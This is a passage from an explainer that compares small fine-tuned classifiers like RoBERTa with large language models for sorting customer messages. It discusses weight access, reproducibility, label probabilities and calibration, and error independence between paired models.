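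Lack of access to the large model's weights is now a weaker reason to use a small model, because many strong models have downloadable weights. Closed models can be fine-tuned only through services that the provider may withdraw, as OpenAI is now doing. To run a strong downloadable model, the shop would have to own or rent better hardware than RoBERTa needs. If its customers' messages can't leave its own computers, a small model may be the only one it can afford.

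A small model can also be kept unchanged, but so can a downloaded large one. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a classifier such as RoBERTa gives the same output for the same input if the software and settings stay fixed, whereas companies sometimes update models under the same name. This matters in research because, in their tests, the choice of model for labelling texts could reverse the direction of a statistical relationship. However, a downloaded large model's results may vary very little between runs. Three runs of Gemma 4 on one of their tasks gave F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

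A small classifier also produces a probability for every label, which cascades and averages need. Many services for large models hide these probabilities or provide only some of them. Even when available, they can be misleading. Goel and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, although the untuned versions were well calibrated. Fine-tuned large models can also supply usable probabilities. The study of research ideas classified using the probabilities from its fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, and the newer decision models are built to return them.

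Finally, fine-tuning the large model on the same labels as the small one makes the two less independent, which the large model's accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose staff have been sending complaints about one courier to the wrong team. If both models train on those messages, they will learn the same mistake and agree. A large model that has never seen the labels may disagree, which would at least prompt someone to look. This may help explain why the small models in Goel and colleagues' experiments could correct so few of the larger models' errors once both had trained on labels for the task.

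But that independence comes from training one model on the labels and not showing them to the other, so neither model has to be small. The shop could fine-tune one large model to sort its messages and use another, untuned, to flag doubtful ones. It's still unclear whether that pair's errors would differ as much as those of RoBERTa and the prompted large models.
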